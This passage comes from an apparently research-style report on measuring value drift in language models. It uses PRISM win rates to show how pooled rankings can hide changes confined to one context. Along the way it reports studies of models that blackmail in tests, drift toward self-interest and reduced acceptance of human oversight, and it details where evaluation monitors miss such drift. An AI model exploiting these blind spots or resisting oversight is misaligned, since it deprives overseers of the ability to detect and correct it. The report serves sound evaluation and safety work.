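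Some training also changes behaviour in contexts unlike the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which it gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. These chats involved no tools, and Claude didn't face the dilemma itself. Training on them still reduced misbehaviour in the blackmail-style tests about as much as training on test-like cases had, with one twenty-eighth as much text. This model also had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour in the automated audit.

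Training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of training on the constitution also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Kutasov and colleagues think examples carry over better when they teach the reasons for an action, but say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

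Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, provide further evidence that corrections can spread. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These were the best of many attempts on faults that public benchmarks already measure well, so they show that broad correction is possible but are weaker evidence that it is typical.

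The content of the examples seems to matter more than their number. Developers therefore can't tell how far a change in behaviour will spread by checking how much training data they add or whether each example looks harmless.

### From bad answers to value rankings

These experiments show that training can change a model's behaviour in only some contexts, but they measure how often the model gives bad answers, not how it orders its values. Either can change without the other. For example, a model that starts to put care above privacy in healthcare may never give an answer that a judge would call misaligned.

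A rise in bad answers doesn't tell us how a ranking would move either. Suppose a model normally chooses honesty over profit 90% of the time and honesty over loyalty 60% of the time. After training, 22.3% of its choices under a coding prompt come from a misaligned character that chooses honesty only 10% of the time in either conflict. The chance that honesty beats profit under that prompt is

0.777 × 0.9 + 0.223 × 0.1 = 0.72

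Honesty still wins by a clear margin. Against loyalty, the same calculation gives 0.49, so those two values swap places. The same rate of bad answers reverses one pair but not the other, and an evaluator could predict this only by knowing beforehand how close the values in each pair were. Running forced-choice dilemmas on Dubiński's models, with and without the Python template, would measure the effect directly.

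Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, came closer to tracking values during training. They asked models 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. They repeated this at regular points in training and measured the change separately for each topic.

A stance such as supporting immigration doesn't show whether a model would rank compassion above security when the two conflict. Each topic also has its own questions, so comparing answers across topics doesn't test the same choice in two contexts.

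Most of the change came early, when the models first learned to follow instructions. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in less than a tenth of the training. Models trained on WildChat also became more neutral on other topics.

The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, three methods for doing this. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer.

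| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The paper describes the changes at this stage as minimal, which fits DPO's effect on support better than SimPO's. Support rose on all three topics under every method, but SimPO raised it more than twice as much for climate change as for abortion. Drift can therefore affect several topics by different amounts.

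## When a pooled ranking hides a change

A developer that compares the pooled rankings of two model versions can calculate which changes confined to particular contexts the comparison would miss. The examples here use Claude Haiku 4.5 because *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) reports its PRISM win rates for all seven professional fields together and for healthcare and defence separately. The starting figures are real, but the changes are hypothetical.

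### The dilution rule

A value's pooled win rate is the average of its win rates r in the separate contexts, weighted by each context's share w of the comparisons:

pooled win rate = w(1) × r(1) + w(2) × r(2) + …

If a value's win rate changes by d in one context and stays the same everywhere else, then

change in pooled win rate = w × d

Each PRISM field supplies one seventh of the comparisons, so a 14-point rise in one field raises the pooled win rate by two points.

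The pooled ranking changes only if one value passes another. A value that trails another by g in the pooled list must gain more than g / w on it in the affected context, where w is that context's share of the pooled data. In PRISM, this threshold is 7g. The same rule applies to a pooled Bradley–Terry fit when every pair is equally common, because the fit then ranks values in the same order as their win rates.

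The table applies the rule to each pair of adjacent values in Claude Haiku's pooled list. The last column assumes that the lower-ranked value rises to 100% in defence and the higher-ranked one falls to zero. All figures are in percentage points.

| Neighbours in the pooled list | Pooled gap | Gain needed in defence to swap them | Largest possible gain in defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism, security | 14.5 | 102 | 112 |
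| Security, benevolence | 6.8 | 48 | 109 |
| Benevolence, self-direction | 6.6 | 46 | 132 |
| Self-direction, tradition | 18.9 | 132 | 94 |
| Tradition, conformity | 1.6 | 11 | 89 |
| Conformity, achievement | 6.1 | 43 | 122 |
| Achievement, stimulation | 5.4 | 38 | 116 |
| Stimulation, hedonism | 4.1 | 29 | 104 |
| Hedonism, power | 22.9 | 160 | 106 |

No change confined to defence could move power off the bottom of the pooled list, but tradition and conformity would swap after a fairly small shift. The pooled order changes most easily where values were almost tied, and those swaps usually matter least.

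### Power wins every comparison in defence

Claude Haiku chose power in 11.9% of its defence comparisons. Suppose a new version chooses power every time in defence and behaves exactly as before in the other six fields. Power's pooled win rate rises from 5.3% to

5.3 + (100 − 11.9) / 7 = 17.9%

Hedonism, the next value up, had 28.2%, so power stays last.

Each comparison that power newly wins is one that another value loses, so the other nine values fall slightly. Each of them is compared with power in a ninth of its defence comparisons, so it can lose at most 11.1 points in defence, or 1.59 points in the pooled list. The closest pair, tradition and conformity, are 1.6 points apart. They would be practically tied if tradition lost the maximum and conformity lost nothing, but that would require the old version to have chosen power in all its defence conflicts with conformity and in none with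 tradition. In any likely case the pooled order is unchanged, and the Spearman correlation between the old and new pooled lists is 1.

In defence, power jumps from tenth to first. If the other nine values keep their order, each drops one place, and the correlation with the old defence ranking is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (81 + 9) / 990 = 0.45

Some of the nine might also swap places. For example, stimulation and hedonism are only 4.4 points apart in defence, but swapping them would lower the correlation only to 0.44.

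A model could start to rank power, meaning status and control, above every other value in military decisions, and a developer who checked only the pooled ranking would see no difference. If power also won every comparison in healthcare, its pooled win rate would reach 31.8%, which would still place it eighth.

Dilution also affects real evaluations. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) compared chatbots' win rates across prompt categories and found that some did far better in one category than their overall rank suggested. The overall ranking under-represented those strengths when the category made up little of the data.

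Pooling behaviours can also hide a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, scored fine-tuned models on seven dimensions of alignment. In a preliminary run, the overall score did not move, although self-interest and willingness to accept human oversight clearly shifted. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two dimensions, so that chance results in the first run couldn't carry over into the main results, and still found a clear shift towards self-interest in models trained on harmful advice.

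### Opposite changes that cancel

When other fields dilute a change in one field, the pooled win rates still shift, even if the ranks stay the same. But opposite changes in two fields of equal size cancel out in the pooled win rates, so neither change can be detected there.

Suppose a new version of Claude Haiku defers more to rules in healthcare and less in defence. In healthcare, conformity gains 30 points and self-direction loses 30, and in defence the reverse happens.

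| | Healthcare before | Healthcare after | Defence before | Defence after | Pooled, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 72.8% (2) | 42.8% (7) | 43.7% (6) | 73.7% (4) | 64.3% (4) |
| Conformity | 33.8% (8) | 63.8% (3) | 60.0% (4) | 30.0% (7) | 43.8% (6) |

The pooled win rates are identical before and after the change, but patients and soldiers would both notice the difference. The correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.68 in healthcare and 0.92 in defence.

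Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation happens in practice. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models to avoid gender bias and then tested them for other biases, such as bias about age or physical appearance. Half the test questions leave out the information needed to answer, so the right choice is an option such as "not answerable". The other half include it. These are Llama 3.1 8B's results on physical appearance:

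| Questions about physical appearance | Correct before training | Correct after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without enough information | 57.6% | 43.3% | −14.3 |
| With enough information | 68.0% | 88.2% | +20.3 |
| All | 62.8% | 65.7% | +3.0 |

The dilution rule predicts almost exactly this three-point rise if each type of question makes up half the total. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the training had helped a little, even though the model had become much more likely to judge people by their looks without evidence. Both changes could have occurred because the model became more willing to name a person instead of choosing "not answerable".

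In the pooled results, all three models improved on every type of bias. But on the questions without enough information to answer them, all three got significantly worse on physical appearance, and Llama also got worse on disability and sexual orientation. These tests measure accuracy in older models, not the order of their values, but pooling can hide a change in a value ranking in the same way.

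### Drift that comes only from the test

A pooled ranking can also change when the model hasn't. Suppose a developer samples dilemmas from real conversations, and more users start asking about their health. Hedonism wins 49.4% of its comparisons in healthcare and averages 24.7% in the other six fields. Achievement wins 26.9% in healthcare and averages 39.5% elsewhere. If healthcare supplies a share s of the test and the other fields split the rest equally, hedonism ranks above achievement when

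49.4s + 24.7(1 − s) > 26.9s + 39.5(1 − s)

which happens once s exceeds about 40%. Hedonism passes stimulation at about 39%. At 50%, self-direction has also overtaken benevolence, and the new pooled list correlates at 0.94 with the original.

The three hypothetical cases show how poorly the pooled correlation can track changes in the model:

| What happens | Pooled correlation, old and new | Healthcare | Defence |
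|---|---|---|---|
| Power wins everything in defence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Self-direction and conformity shift in opposite directions | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Healthcare grows from a seventh of the test to half, and the model stays the same | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer who investigated only when the pooled correlation fell would investigate the one case in which nothing had happened to the model.

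Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar problem with human raters. In their invented example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The chatbot learns to say little about a grant for low-income students. If more low-income students signed up, the pooled preference could reverse without any student changing their mind.

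False drift is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose hedonism's win rate falls by three points in each of seven fields while healthcare grows from a seventh of the test to half. Hedonism's pooled win rate still rises, from 28.2% to 34.0%. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls this an association reversal. It uses the name Yule's association paradox for a relationship that appears in the total but in none of the groups, as happens when the test changes and the model doesn't. Paraschou and colleagues also liken their result to Simpson's paradox, but their two types of question moved in opposite directions, so partial cancellation is a better description.

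The remedy is to give each context a fixed weight and use the same weights for both versions. The developer calculates each value's win rate separately in each context, then averages those win rates with the fixed weights. If no win rate has changed in any context, the average can't change either. If the developer has already collected data with different mixes, it can split the pooled change into two parts:

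change = sum of (old share × change in win rate) + sum of (change in share × new win rate)

In the Simpson's paradox example, the first part, which is the only part that is drift in the model, is −3.0 points. The second part is +8.8, for a total of +5.8.

PRISM already uses equal weights, which suit a comparison of versions but don't show how often a value wins in actual use. Measuring that requires weights based on what users ask. A developer could publish both figures, as long as it keeps the weights for comparing versions constant.

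How much the mix matters depends on the data. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 tests of language models' abilities and reduced the share of over-represented subjects. Average scores shifted substantially on tests where models did much better in some subjects than others, but stayed fairly stable on the rest. *LivingArena* (2026), in which models compete by questioning one another, compared a tournament where the models chose their own subjects with six single-subject tournaments weighted equally. The two overall rankings correlated at 0.976, and no model moved by more than one place, although the single-subject rankings differed considerably.

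Even when the weights of contexts are fixed, the scores from a Bradley–Terry fit may change with how often each pair of values is compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no scores can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly, the fit finds the closest approximation, weighting the error on each pair by how often the pair appears. If a new test compares power with hedonism more often than the old one did, the fitted scores can therefore change even though every choice probability is the same. A developer should also fix how often each pair appears within each context.

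### Pooled scores shrink

Tracking Bradley–Terry scores as well as ranks catches more, but pooling makes the differences between scores smaller than their average across contexts. Suppose privacy leads care by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, and the two contexts are equally common. Privacy then wins 95.3% of the time in the first and 73.1% in the second, or 84.2% overall. The pooled gap is

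ln(0.842 / 0.158) = 1.67

and not the average of 2. As Fang and colleagues write the mixture model, it averages the probabilities of winning, not the scores. Near 100%, even a large rise in the score adds little to the probability.

| Gap in first context | Gap in second context | Average gap | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 1.09 |

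The second and third rows could be two versions of one model. In the first context, the old version chooses care over privacy in about 1 of 21 conflicts and the new version in about 1 of 400, but the pooled gap grows by only 0.18.

A pooled score can understate drift even when the drift is the same size in every context. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* describes a hypothetical drug that raises the chance of an outcome from 50% to 75% in men and from 25% to 50% in women, which triples the odds in both groups. In a population that is one quarter men, the overall chance rises from 31.25% to 56.25%, and the odds rise only 2.83-fold. If the two groups were contexts and the drug were a new round of training, the pooled score would understate a change that was identical in both. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis*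 (2022) shows that the pooled log-odds ratio is closer to zero than the one within groups whenever the outcome also depends on the group. It adds that the pooled ratio can almost never be written as a weighted average of the group ratios.

With three or more values, the scores may not reproduce the pooled win rates. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) notes that in chatbot rankings, a single list of Bradley–Terry scores need not match the win probabilities averaged over categories. Averaged win rates are therefore easier to interpret than pooled scores when detecting drift, because they follow the dilution rule exactly.

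In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 89,000 votes comparing 52 chatbots and found that pooling languages greatly compressed the differences between the chatbots' scores. The scores spread out roughly a hundred times more when they fitted a separate ranking for each language. They attribute this to groups of users with consistent but conflicting preferences.

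Compression is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers fitted rankings of 52 chatbots to groups with as few as 50 votes, and so little data can easily produce extreme scores. They also judged each ranking on the votes used to fit it, which favours the smaller groups. Their other evidence is that opposing votes on the same pair of chatbots cancelled out 72% of all decisive votes (nearly two thirds, according to the paper's summary). But 72% would also cancel out if every user had the same tastes and the better chatbot in each pair won 64% of the time.

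### When pooling does show the change

A pooled ranking can reveal drift confined to one context if that context is a large part of the test. If power won all its comparisons in defence, it would pass hedonism in the pooled list once defence made up about 22% to 24% of the comparisons, depending on how many of power's new wins were against hedonism. The change in order would therefore show up if defence were one of four equal fields, but not if it were one of seven.

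A change in one context is also easier to see in a pooled ranking when two items are nearly tied. Conformity needs to gain only 11 points on tradition in one field to pass it. A small change in one writing task could likewise change the pooled order of the closely matched human-life outcomes that Trhlik and colleagues used. But a swap between near-ties could equally come from a trivial change or from sampling error.

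The simplest improvement is to track pooled win rates along with ranks. Power's win rate would more than triple, from 5.3% to 17.9%, which should prompt a closer look even though its rank stays the same. But pooled win rates can't show whether power rose by about 13 points in every field or by 88 points in one, and they would hide the cancelling shifts in conformity and self-direction. Separate win rates for each field would show both.

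If the test leaves out a context, w is zero and a change there does not affect the pooled win rate, however large it is. Stratified fits and mixture models cannot reveal the change either, because they have no choices from that context to analyse. For example, a test could easily omit the coding prompt that triggered misbehaviour in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

A model's reasoning setting can also hide a change, although developers rarely think of it as a context. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until the share reached 90%. Operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a test with reasoning on may leave out the setting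 in which people use the model. Readings of the model's internal activity showed the shift even with reasoning on, but outside evaluators of closed models can't take such readings.

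## How finely to split a ranking

Separate rankings for each context detect changes confined to a few contexts, which a pooled ranking dilutes, but they are noisier and produce more false alarms. The best split depends on how large a change the developer needs to detect and how many contexts that change is likely to affect.

### What PRISM's sample sizes can detect

In PRISM, each value takes part in 405 comparisons in each of seven fields, or 2,835 in all. Suppose a developer runs the benchmark on an old and a new version of a model. The calculation below estimates how much a value's win rate must change before the developer can expect to notice, assuming that all comparisons are independent and that win rates are near 50%.

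The first step is the noise. A win rate near 50% from n comparisons has a variance of 0.25/n, and the difference between two versions has twice that, so its standard error is

√(0.5 / n)

This is 3.5 points for one field and 1.33 points for the pooled ranking.

The second step is to set the threshold for raising an alarm. A single test at the usual 5% level flags differences of more than about 2 standard errors. Ten values in seven fields make 70 tests, so three or four would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The threshold rises to 3.4 standard errors for 70 tests and 2.8 for the pooled ranking's ten.

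The third step is to account for power, the chance of detecting a real change. A true change exactly at the threshold raises an alarm only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For 80% power, the change must exceed the threshold by another 0.8 standard errors. Kaplan uses the same rule for a single test, where the smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors.

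| | Separate field rankings | Pooled ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 3.5 points | 1.33 points |
| Number of tests | 70 | 10 |
| Standard errors needed | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Smallest detectable change, if all fields share it | about 15 points | about 5 points |
| Smallest detectable change, if only one field has it | about 15 points | about 34 points |

By the dilution rule, the last figure for the pooled ranking is seven times the one above it, before rounding.

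If Claude Haiku's win rate for conformity in defence fell from 60% to 40%, the pooled win rate would fall by 2.9 points, too little to distinguish from noise, but the defence ranking would very probably show the drop. If conformity instead fell by 8 points in every field, the pooled ranking would show it clearly, and most of the field rankings would not. When three of the seven fields change by the same amount, the two approaches are about equally likely to detect the change. When more than three do, pooling is more likely to detect it.

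A developer can analyse the same choices both by field and pooled across fields. This takes 80 tests, 70 for the fields and ten for the pooled comparison, and can detect changes of about 15 points in one field and 6 points across all fields. Adding the pooled comparison therefore barely reduces sensitivity to changes within a field.

Kaplan points out that halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. To detect a 5-point change in any single field, PRISM would need about 125,000 choices per version instead of 14,175.

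### How far the assumptions matter

Win rates near 50% are the noisiest, so the figures are too pessimistic for values at either end of a ranking. Claude Haiku chose power in 11.9% of its defence comparisons, and a rise of about 11 points from there would be detectable in the defence ranking. The rise in defence would have to be about 17 points to be detectable in the pooled ranking.

When comparisons depend on each other, the figures are usually too optimistic. PRISM's 405 comparisons per value and field cover only 81 conditions, because each condition has five stories. If a model always made the same choice in all five, and the developer wanted to generalise to situations outside the benchmark, the 405 comparisons would give only as much information as 81 independent ones, and the detectable change would rise to about 33 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the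 effect of related questions on three tests of language models. In one test, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

Miller also recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each, which cancels out whatever makes a question easy or hard for both. PRISM can't fully do this because each model writes its own dilemmas, although two versions could still be compared condition by condition. If the dilemmas were fixed and two versions disagreed on only 10% of a value's 405 dilemmas in a field, the comparison could detect a change of about 7 points instead of 15.

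A developer can check all of this by testing the old version twice. Kaplan did so for 40 model configurations. On questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the difference was significant in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Results for an unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so it is safer to run both versions on the same instance.

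When a comparison finds no significant change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. If a value's win rate in one PRISM field is identical in two versions, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 points. Finding no significant change in one field therefore doesn't rule out a shift large enough to swap several neighbouring values.

### Testing whether a split is warranted

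Before splitting a ranking, an analyst can test whether the contexts differ at all. The likelihood-ratio test compares the pooled fit (9 free parameters in PRISM) with the stratified fit (63). The extra 54 parameters describe the interaction between value and context, meaning how far each value's score in a field departs from its overall score. The test statistic is

2 × (log-likelihood of stratified fit − log-likelihood of pooled fit)

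If all seven fields share one ranking, the statistic averages about 54 in large samples and exceeds 72 only 5% of the time. So the stratified fit must raise the log-likelihood by more than 36 to justify the split.

A similar test can show whether drift is confined to some fields. In one model, each value has its own score in each field, and the new version shifts that score by the same amount in every field. This takes 63 + 9 = 72 parameters. In the other, each field is fitted separately in each version, which takes 126. The difference is again 54 parameters, and a significant result means that the change was not the same in every field. It doesn't show which field changed, and a test spread over 54 parameters is less sensitive to one large change than one aimed at the right value and field.

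Related stories inflate this statistic too, but a permutation test avoids the problem. For each combination of value pair, severity level and deadline, the analyst shuffles the field labels at random, keeping each set of five stories together, and recalculates the statistic. A few thousand shuffles show how often chance alone produces a statistic as high as the real one.

With 14,175 choices, even a trivial difference between fields may be statistically significant, so held-out prediction is a better guide to whether the split is useful. The analyst fits both models to most of the conditions and checks which predicts the remaining choices more accurately. As with hidden classes, the analyst should hold out whole groups, here all five stories for a condition.

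Once the analyst has split the ranking, the Bonferroni correction may be stricter than necessary. False-discovery control allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among all alarms. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the 70 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than

its position in the list × 0.05 / 70

Every test up to that position counts as a discovery. If about ten of the 70 win rates have really changed, the threshold is roughly ten times looser than Bonferroni's, and the smallest detectable change falls from 15 points to about 12. The procedure helps least when drift is most confined, with almost no gain if only one win rate has changed. Its standard guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, but within a field, one value's win rate can rise only if another's falls.

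In a case study for *evalci*, a software library that includes these corrections, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine language models' published scores on a test of 14,042 questions, about as many as PRISM has dilemmas. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons with a refinement of Bonferroni's method, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so an analysis of individual answers might have separated more of the models.

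The analyst must also decide which tests belong together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of people's preferences between chatbots in French, corrected separately for each family of related tests. If each PRISM field were its own family of ten tests, a change of about 13 points would be detectable, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the seven fields could reach about 30%.

### Partial pooling

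An analyst doesn't have to choose between one shared score and seven unrelated ones. In partial pooling, a value's score in a context is its overall score plus a deviation:

s(i, c) = s(i) + d(i, c)

The fit penalises large deviations by subtracting the sum of d² / (2τ²) from the log-likelihood, where τ is the typical size of a real deviation. The analyst usually estimates τ from the data. If τ is close to zero, the result is the pooled fit, and if τ is very large, it is the stratified fit. For values in between, contexts with little data stay near the overall ranking, while contexts with more data can depart from it.

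*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) used a model of this type, a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model, to combine clinicians' judgements about questions in mental healthcare. Fitting each question separately risked overfitting, so the researchers gave each clinician parameters that carried over between questions. This smoothed the results but kept real differences between clinicians.

The same smoothing can delay the detection of confined drift. On the scale of win rates, the fit keeps roughly this share of an observed deviation:

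τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ² is the sampling variance, 0.25/n. Suppose real deviations are typically 5 points, and conformity has always had the same win rate in one field as elsewhere. In a new version, it falls by 20 points in that field only.

| Comparisons in the field | Share of the deviation kept | Average estimate of the 20-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29% | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 50% | 10 points |
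| 405 | 80% | 16 points |

If the developer investigates only when the estimate exceeds 10 points, it would usually miss this fall until the field had more than 100 comparisons. Large deviations were rare in earlier versions, so the fit shrinks the first one as if it were mostly noise. That assumption is sensible for describing a stable model but poor for monitoring one that training has just changed. The developer could publish the partially pooled rankings and use the raw win rates to look for drift. Alternatively, it could use a penalty that allows a few large deviations while still shrinking the small ones.

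### Letting the data choose the split

PRISM's seven fields are someone's guess about which contexts matter. A Bradley–Terry tree chooses the split from a list of recorded features instead. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes the method, including an extension to longer rankings:

1. Fit one ranking to all the data.
2. For each feature, test whether the scores are stable across its values.
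3. If they are not, split the data on the feature with the strongest instability, at the point that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat within each part until no feature shows significant instability.

For example, *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) ranked recommendation algorithms, which suggest products or films, on many datasets. The rankings stayed largely stable across datasets where the order of a user's actions mattered, but on other datasets they depended mostly on the numbers of users and interactions. The researchers could then predict a new dataset's ranking by following the branches that matched its features.

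For a language model's values, the features could include the field, the deadline, the persona, the prompt's length, whether reasoning is on and the model version. If the tree split the defence choices by version but left healthcare whole, that would be direct evidence that values had drifted in defence but not in healthcare. The tree could also reveal a split that applies across subjects, such as the Python template that triggered misbehaviour in Dubiński and colleagues' models, but only if someone had recorded whether each prompt used a template.

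*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and scores chatbots separately for each prompt. It started from a practical problem at Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Only 0.6% of the prompts there concern SQL, a language for querying databases. A stable ranking of chatbots for SQL needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, so the site would have to collect around a million votes in total.

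"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" replaces the last layer of a small language model with one that outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 chatbots. It trains the model on up to 1.5 million votes to predict from a prompt which chatbot would win. Similar prompts lead to similar scores, so votes on one prompt also improve the predictions for others like it.

The best version predicted people's choices much better than a pooled ranking did on 41,507 votes left out of the training. Its advantage over the pooled ranking was several times the pooled ranking's advantage over a coin flip. The researchers also built a system that sent each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. It beat the best single chatbot on the site by 25 points overall, and by 51 points when each was judged on its worst category. The larger gap suggests that the chatbots had specific weaknesses that didn't show in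 their pooled scores.

The scores for individual prompts can also be combined. For Chinese and for mathematics, averaging the predictions for 100 to 250 prompts came close to the ranking from a separate fit, which required thousands of votes. The researchers also used the system to check whether switching from one OpenAI model to another would make answers worse on particular topics. It predicted that o1-mini would be much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

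These rankings compare chatbots using people's votes. A ranking of values would compare items such as privacy and care, using the language model's own choices instead of votes. The same mathematics would apply, but the low data requirement would not carry over, because it depends on the 1.5 million votes used in training. By comparison, PRISM collects 14,175 choices per model. However, a developer can write thousands of dilemmas on any subject and have the model answer them all in a day, rather than waiting for users to ask about a subject such as SQL.

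To measure drift, the developer must collect choices from the new version of the model and retrain the network, because a network trained on the old version's choices has no information about the new one. For a context that the new choices don't cover, the network will still produce a precise-looking ranking based on similar prompts. That ranking will be wrong if the model's own training changed it only in the missing context.

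### How certain a context's ranking is

Finer rankings need some measure of uncertainty, which Frick and colleagues' predictions for single prompts lack. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate a range of plausible ranks for each chatbot. They first find confidence intervals for the differences between its score and every other chatbot's, wide enough that all the intervals hold together 95% of the time. If a chatbot clearly loses to b others and clearly beats a others out of M in total, its rank lies between

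b + 1 and M − a

They applied this to ten chatbots, using a dataset of about 140,000 votes with ten tags for the type of prompt. Many of the ranges of plausible ranks were wide. For creative writing, Qwen-Max ranked sixth, but its range ran from first to tenth. A few results were clear, such as Grok-4's first place for prompts that asked for something specific, where no other rank was plausible.

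This method also applies to values. In PRISM, power ranks sixth for DeepSeek V3.2 in defence, with a win rate of 43.0%. With 405 comparisons per value, two win rates must differ by about 10 points to be clearly separate under the same kind of correction. Based on the win rates Lee reports, four values are clearly above power and two are clearly below it, so power could rank anywhere from fifth to eighth. Even eighth would be higher than its overall rank of ninth, although that rank is somewhat uncertain too.

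Avelar Menendez and colleagues also limit the number of parameters by giving each chatbot a base score and one adjustment per tag, then adding them up. Ten values in seven fields under four personas would need 252 parameters in a full split but only 90 in an additive model. But if an AI model's ranking changed only in defence under one persona, an additive model would spread the change over all of defence and all of that persona's choices.

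Even in a large pooled ranking, first place can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena was enough to change which chatbot came first. Those votes were chosen for their influence, so losing the same number at random would do far less harm. Rankings from a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written prompts were more robust. A developer could run the same check when a model's value ranking changes in one context, to see whether the change depends on a handful of dilemmas.

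### Finding out when a ranking changed

The calculations so far assume that we know which version made each choice. Outside evaluators often don't, because providers sometimes update models without changing their names. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under that name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

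Change-point detection looks for the date of a change in a continuous series of comparisons. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, divide the series into segments and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each. Every extra segment improves the fit, so they add a fixed penalty per segment and choose the division with the lowest total:

sum of each segment's negative log-likelihood + penalty × number of segments

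They proved that the method finds the right number of changes, and roughly the right dates, if the changes are large and far enough apart. When every pair is equally likely to appear, the condition is that

(comparisons between changes) × (size of change)²

exceeds a quantity that grows with the square of the number of items. A change half as large therefore needs four times as many comparisons, and so does a list with twice as many values. Lopsided pairs, in which one value almost always wins, make detection harder still.

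The same scaling is why the series should be split by context. If a change affects only one of seven equal fields, it shifts the pooled scores about a seventh as much as that field's own scores, so the pooled series needs about 49 times as many comparisons to detect it. The pooled series collects comparisons seven times as fast, so it takes about seven times as long to detect the change.

Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, add information about the items, such as a basketball team's attacking strength. They choose the number of segments by minimum description length, which selects the division that gives the shortest complete description of the data. Each new segment must shorten the description of the results by more than the length needed to record its date and scores. The added information describes the items, not the context, so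 an evaluator would still have to run the method separately for each field or adapt it.

### Comparing the options

The next table compares four schemes, each using PRISM's 14,175 choices per version and the same assumptions as before. The third scheme divides each field's choices equally among four personas.

| Scheme | Smallest detectable confined change | Choices needed to detect 15 points | What it misses |
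|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled only | 34 points in one field | 72,000 | Opposite changes that cancel |
| Seven fields | 15 points in one field | 14,000 | Changes confined to one persona, unless they are very large |
| Seven fields by four personas | 32 points in one field under one persona | 66,000 | Small changes, and contexts nobody labelled |
| Every prompt | Unknown | Unknown; Frick and colleagues used up to 1.5 million votes | Changes in prompts unlike those used for training |

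Splitting one list into seven, one per field, clearly improves detection of drift confined to particular fields. Splitting every field again by the four personas, which makes 28 lists, is harder to justify because it needs nearly five times as much data to keep the same sensitivity. But with only seven lists, a change that appeared under just one persona would have to reach about 59 points to be detected. A developer with good reason to worry about one persona could test it separately in the fields where it is used.

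*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that the standard model gives no guidance on which pair to compare next. The model also gives no guidance on which context to sample next, so the developer has to decide where collecting more choices would be most useful.

### Choosing contexts by stakes

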